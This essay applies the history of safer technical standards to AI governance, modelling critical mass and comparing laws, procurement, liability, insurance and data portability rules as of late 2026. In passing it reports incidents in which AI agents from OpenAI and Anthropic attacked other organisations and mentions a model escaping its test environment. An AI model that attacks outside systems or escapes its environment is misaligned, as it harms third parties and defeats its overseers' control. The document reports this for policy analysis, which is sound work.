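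DNSSEC may still spread further if it becomes easier to set up. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues) studies a way to automate part of the process, much as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. Signed records of what an AI agent may buy could run into the same difficulty as DNSSEC. A large payment company could help by requiring these records for agents' purchases, or by charging less when they are included.

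### Who could force the change

| Case | Who could force the change | Who paid | Was compliance visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HTTPS** | Browser makers | Sponsors for free certificates; websites and hosts for installation | Yes, to every browser |
| **Oil tankers** | Countries that controlled ports | Shipowners | Yes for equipment; rarely for discharges |
| **Chip cards** | Payment networks | Banks for cards; shops for terminals | Yes, in each transaction |
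| **Post-quantum cryptography** | Governments for their own systems; browser makers and large hosts for parts of the web | System owners and hosts | Yes on public connections; often not inside private systems |
| **DNSSEC** | Nobody for most names | Domain owners and the companies that manage their names | Yes, to anyone who looked up the name |

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name records, shows that visible compliance is not enough to spread a standard. Anyone can check whether a domain is signed, but few people lose anything when it isn't. Browsers could in principle have refused unsigned domains, but with only about 1% of .com domains signed, this would have blocked most of the web. Refusing access to non-adopters is most useful once other measures have brought in enough adopters.

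The companies that control access to AI could favour their own models, as could developers who run their own standards body. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, and the large cloud companies sell models that they developed or helped to fund, whereas ports did not build tankers. An independent body could write the rules and leave the cloud companies to enforce them.

All five cases were chosen after the fact, and the successes are easier to explain now than they would have been to predict. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter predicted that requirements for some users, software subsidies and bundling with other useful features would together be enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted. Their reasoning was sensible, but they were too optimistic. There may be many cases in which somebody who controlled access tried to impose a safer standard and failed, and five well-known examples cannot show how often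 that happens. As with QWERTY and nuclear reactors, nobody can rerun the history without one of the causes to see whether the outcome would change.

The cases also mostly involved well-defined technical fixes. Engineers could agree on whether a page was encrypted or a tanker had separate tanks, but experts often disagree about what makes an AI system safe. A company that controlled access could therefore impose the wrong standard, and its power would make the mistake harder to undo. The comparison is closest for narrow safeguards, such as a login on a server that holds private data, where people already agree on the fix and can check whether it is in place.

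## Which government measures can get a safer standard adopted?

Browsers, ports and payment networks spread safer standards because they controlled something that other people needed. A government can do the same for a whole market by making a standard compulsory. It can also buy the safer product, make people pay for the accidents they cause, or subsidize early adopters. The formula for critical mass gives a rough comparison of these measures.

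In the earlier example with a critical mass of 55%, compatibility with everyone else is worth 10 to each user (*n*), switching costs 2 (*k*), the safer standard's own benefits are worth 1 (*q*) and the two standards do not work together (*c* = 0).

| Measure | What the safer standard needs |
|---|---|
| **None** | 55% of the market |
| **Users pay for 3 more units of the harm they cause** | 40% |
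| **Government pays the whole switching cost** | 45% |
| **Both of these** | 30% |
| **Public buyers, 30% of the market, all adopt** | Another 25% of the market, or 36% of private buyers |
| **Penalty above 11 for staying** | Nothing; even the first user gains by switching |

If everyone in this market switched, each user would be 1 unit worse off, because they would lose 2 units by switching and gain only 1. A government therefore has a reason to act only if the safer standard protects other people. If it prevents 3 units of harm to them for each user, society would gain 2 units per user if everyone switched.

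### Minimum rules

A penalty for keeping the dominant standard has to be large at first, because the first user to switch gives up 10 in network benefits. Once 55% have switched, the rest follow to stay compatible. A law can therefore exempt small firms, as long as the firms it covers make up more than 55% of the market.

A law that covers only some developers can get a shared protocol adopted, but not most safety practices. A developer exempt from testing gains an advantage while its rivals test, so a law that requires testing has to cover every developer near the frontier.

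The main laws so far require large developers to plan for severe risks and disclose what they do. The table draws on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act (general-purpose models)** | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Document models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
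| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Starts in early 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Bill in the House of Representatives | Yearly audits, continuous outside verification, obedience to emergency orders |

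The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models come with a voluntary code of practice. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while a company that refuses must show this another way. This makes the code the easiest option, so it can become a common standard without being compulsory. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but they must still obey the law if they offer such models in the EU.

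The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some were about safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October, the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply too late to prevent the escape.

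Fines also need to be large enough to outweigh the advantage of skipping a safeguard. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in every eight minutes at that rate. A developer that expected to lose many customers from a month's delay might prefer to pay New York's fine.

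State laws can still shape what developers do across the country. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then amended it to match California's law more closely. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can write one set of documents for both. Where the laws differ, it may be simplest to follow the stricter one everywhere. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

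The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, a power that the White House accord lacks. The bill covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which could see their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack.

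The bill's future is uncertain. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Trahan, its Democratic co-author, released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump could veto the bill. His administration has already opposed a similar bill in Utah, a Republican state, calling it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The Utah bill later died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*,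 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether these laws prevent accidents. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so its requirement to publish a safety framework was not enough to prevent the attack. The law may still help if regulators learn from the reports which safeguards fail.

### Public purchasing

A government can create demand for a safer standard by buying products that use it, without requiring anyone else to do so. If public buyers make up 30% of the market and all adopt the standard, it needs another 25% of the market to win adoption. But public buyers often choose separately, and if only half of them adopt it, it needs another 40%.

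In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found evidence that public purchases can influence private ones. They studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities used the standard more than developers in similar cities without the requirement, and more local professionals trained in it. AI suppliers might likewise learn to meet a safety standard for the government and then sell systems that meet it to everyone.

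Purchasing rules can reward qualities other than safety. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

Governments can also penalise a supplier for placing restrictions on the use of its products, as the Trump administration did when it banned agencies from using Anthropic's Claude. It also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could discourage government contractors from using the company's products. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026 the administration was considering an order that might tighten the terms of federal contracts and limit companies' efforts to block government use of their models.

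Defenders of the government's position argue that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But the dispute gave other suppliers a reason to avoid restrictions that a government might dislike.

If public buyers make up 30% of the market and reject a safer standard, it must win 79% of private buyers to reach 55% of the whole market. Anthropic grew rapidly despite the ban, probably because private customers can choose an assistant without matching the government's choice. A small supplier that depended on public contracts, or one selling a protocol that had to work with government systems, would have found the same ban much harder to survive.

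### Liability and insurance

Liability law could make users of the dominant standard pay for the 3 units of harm they now cause to others. The safer standard would then be worth 4 to them instead of 1, and its critical mass would fall to 40%. But if victims recovered only a third of their losses, the safer standard would be worth 2 and its critical mass would be 50%.

Victims may not recover their losses because they cannot prove what went wrong or because the company cannot pay. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only about 1% of it. The threat of a lawsuit then gives the company far too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

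The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Businesses cannot use the directive to claim their own losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

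Victims in the United States rely mainly on ordinary state law. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers, but Trahan's July summary includes no new right for victims to claim compensation. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules.

Insurance can turn the small chance of a disaster into a yearly premium. Suppose a less safe agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a safer one has a 0.4% chance. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $40,000, so an insurer that can tell the agents apart should charge about $60,000 less a year for the safer one. A business that would ignore a remote danger might notice the difference in premiums.

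Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude certain harms from generative AI. In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley had proposed a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A blanket exclusion provides no discount for a safer system, but cautious businesses may choose one anyway because they would have to pay for their own accidents.

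Specialist insurers require evidence before covering an AI system. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model first and can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to the AIUC-1 tests. These policies reward safety only if the tests predict accidents, and insurers have few past claims with which to check whether they do.

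A government could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. But if insurers refused to cover frontier models, the law would amount to a ban. A possible compromise is the US law on nuclear power, which requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share any accident costs beyond that coverage, up to a limit. A similar law would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but the public would still bear losses above the limit.

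### Temporary support for early adopters

Paying everyone's switching cost lowers the critical mass from 55% to 45%, but it does not persuade the first user to move. That user would still gain only 1 from the safer standard and lose 10 in network benefits. If users look only at the standard's present share *x*, a government would have to pay the next one

11 − 20*x*

which is 11 for the first user, 5 when 30% have switched and nothing at 55%. In a market of 1,000 firms, it would pay about 3,025 in total, or an average of 5.5 to each of the first 550. The other 450 would then switch without payment.

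Jordi Brandts and David Cooper tested whether support has to be large or permanent in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). Players in groups of four acted as employees of a firm, each choosing to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each earned

200 − 5 × own hours + *B* × the lowest hours in the group

where *B* was a bonus rate. At first *B* was 6, so each player earned 240 if all four worked 40 hours and 200 if none worked. A player who worked 10 hours instead of 0 gave up 50 and got back 60 only if the other three worked at least 10 hours too. It was worth trying only for someone at least 83% sure that they would. Most groups settled at or near the bottom.

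Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14, which lowered the confidence needed for that first step to 63%, 50% or 36%. Effort rose, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. When they later reduced the bonus, players who had reached a higher level of effort mostly stayed there.

This suggests that modest, temporary support can have a lasting effect if everybody notices it at the same time. The bonus also went to every member of a successful group, including the most reluctant, whereas the prize in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment went only to early movers, and only half of the societies in that experiment changed.

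The result applies to assurance games. All four players were better off at high effort even after the bonus fell, so none had a reason to reduce effort. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer could take a subsidy for testing and stop testing when the subsidy ended, so a permanent rule would work better. Groups of four also resemble a few frontier developers more than a market with thousands of firms.

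Public money goes more to testing than to adoption. The Paypers reports that New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will evaluate advanced systems, has $55 million in donations and capital. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Publicly funded tests could help a safer start-up prove its quality without paying for an audit.

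### Moving chat history and memory

A data portability rule for AI assistants would let users take their chat history and the assistant's memory of them to another service, which would lower the switching cost, *k*. If *k* fell from 2 to 0.5, the safer standard's critical mass would fall from 55% to 47.5%.

The same rule would make the safer standard easier to leave. With a switching cost of 2, users go back to the dominant standard only if the safer standard's share falls below 35%. If the rule lowers the switching cost to 0.5, they go back if that share falls below 42.5%. The rule would therefore make a safer standard with 40% of the market lose users it would otherwise keep.

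Network effects matter less for assistants, so portability mostly helps whichever assistant people already prefer. They might prefer a safer one because it protects their data, or a less safe one because it refuses fewer requests.

Current laws only partly cover AI memory. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the data they have given a company, in a format that another company's software can read. This should cover a user's own messages but probably not everything in an assistant's memory, because EU regulators' guidance excludes conclusions that a company has drawn from the data. From July 2027, Utah's Digital Choice Act will require social media services to let users move their data, including their network of contacts, to rivals, but it does not require this for chatbot memory.

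By lowering switching costs, portability can also affect whether one company takes over the whole market. Chen (2009), in *Switching Costs in Network Industries*, simulated two firms with equally good products and found that switching costs can make this outcome either less or more likely. They give the larger firm a reason to raise prices for its captive customers, so it loses some of them to the smaller firm and the market stays shared. But they also make a lead last longer, so the firms compete harder to get ahead and the one that falls behind gives up sooner.

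This table shows when the market tipped in one set of simulations, with switching costs from 0 to 3. Chen's units differ from those in the critical-mass formula.

| Strength of network effects | Switching costs at which the market tips |
|---|---|
| **1** | None |
| **2** | 0.25 to 1.5 |
| **3** | 0 to 2.25 |
| **4** | 0 to 3 |

With network effects of strength 2, cutting the switching cost from 1 to 0 prevents the market from tipping, but cutting it from 2 to 1 causes it to tip. A portability rule that lowers the switching cost without eliminating it could therefore be worse for a small, safer firm than no rule. With network effects of strength 4, portability does not affect whether the market tips.

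Chen concludes that removing switching costs may make tipping much less likely, especially when network effects are modest. In the model, customers consider only their immediate benefits, and neither product is safer. AI assistants probably resemble the top row most closely, so a portability rule is unlikely to lead to one company dominating the market. Such a rule could be riskier for a platform that many businesses build connected tools for.

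### Connecting rival systems

An interoperability rule raises *c* instead of lowering *k*. As the earlier examples showed, that would raise the safer standard's critical mass in this market, because the standard's own benefits are smaller than the switching cost.

The effect reverses if users also have to pay for the 3 units of harm, because the benefits of switching then exceed the switching cost. A government should therefore make the safer standard worth choosing before it connects the two standards, or do both at once.

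The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open some features to rivals. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should let competing AI services use Android features that are available to Gemini. This access could help a safer assistant reach people who now use Gemini because it comes with their phone, but it would help a less safe assistant just as much unless the rules also set a minimum level of security.

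### Fixing a standard too early

A government that makes a standard dominant also makes it harder to replace. If a better one appears later, with the same benefits and switching cost as in the original example, it will also need 55% of the market.

Suppose a regulator has to choose between two safeguards for the next ten years. One prevents 50 accidents a year and the other 20, but it will take two years to find out which is better. Choosing now prevents 35 a year on average, or 350 in total. Waiting two years and then choosing the better one prevents 400. Choosing now and switching after two years if the choice was wrong prevents 470 on average, though changing safeguards might be expensive.

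Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported transparency laws first because detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have missed the most important risks. By 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough to require outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This order makes sense if the early disclosures help to design the later tests, but less so if legislators stop at disclosure.

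The EU set deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before the technical standards were ready. It has postponed many of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. Legal 500 reports that late standards were one reason for the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU bought time without fixing the law's excessive demands. The delay also disadvantaged companies that had prepared on time, because their rivals could put off the expense for sixteen months.

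Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule. Under the June draft of the federal bill, both the audit requirements and a freeze on some state AI laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Three years may still be too long for a freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind the state's failed bill, called it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

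When a rule should expire depends on the problem it addresses. A shared protocol can survive without the rule that spread it, because users want to stay compatible. Testing before release may stop as soon as the rule expires, since each developer can gain by skipping it. For testing, a regular review that can change the tests would be safer than an expiry date. New York's AI office will publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but the legislature would still have to act on them.

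According to Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress might have to pass another law to cover them.

### Rules that reward paperwork

A law can also improve companies' documents more than their safety. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and completes nine, while another promises three and completes all three. If the law only requires developers to follow their own plans, it punishes the first for doing three times as much testing as the second but missing one test, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

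Minimum requirements for the plans reduce this problem. The FRONTIER Act would have an official write these requirements within 180 days. Independent organisations would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards worked, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test focuses on results rather than paperwork, but two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

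A new EU ban shows how a rule based on outcomes can be more precise. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A general image generator breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

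Inspectors can test an image generator by trying to make it produce the banned images, but they cannot test for rare catastrophes in the same way. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Inspectors would need about three million uses without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Rules for such risks also have to require specific precautions, such as isolating a model from the internet during testing, even though a company might follow them without much thought.

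### Moving activity abroad

Strict rules may lead companies to offer their products elsewhere. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns that inconsistent state laws could make some services unavailable in the strictest states.

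A developer cannot escape every law by moving its headquarters. New York's RAISE Act applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's rules similarly apply to developers that offer models in the EU. A developer that wants to keep its customers in either place has to comply, wherever its offices are.

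Controlling access to customers works less well against dangers that arise before release. A developer could train a model and use it internally in a country with lax rules, and an accident there could still harm people elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but only by developers with enough connection to the United States.

Governments can make developers less likely to leave a strict market by adopting the same rule. Suppose a developer makes $100 million a year in profit in each of five states, before compliance costs, and complying with the rule costs $200 million a year. If only one state adopts the rule, the developer would leave, because complying would cost more than it makes there. If all five adopt it and one set of tests satisfies them all, the developer would comply, because leaving would mean losing $500 million in profit to avoid a $200 million cost.
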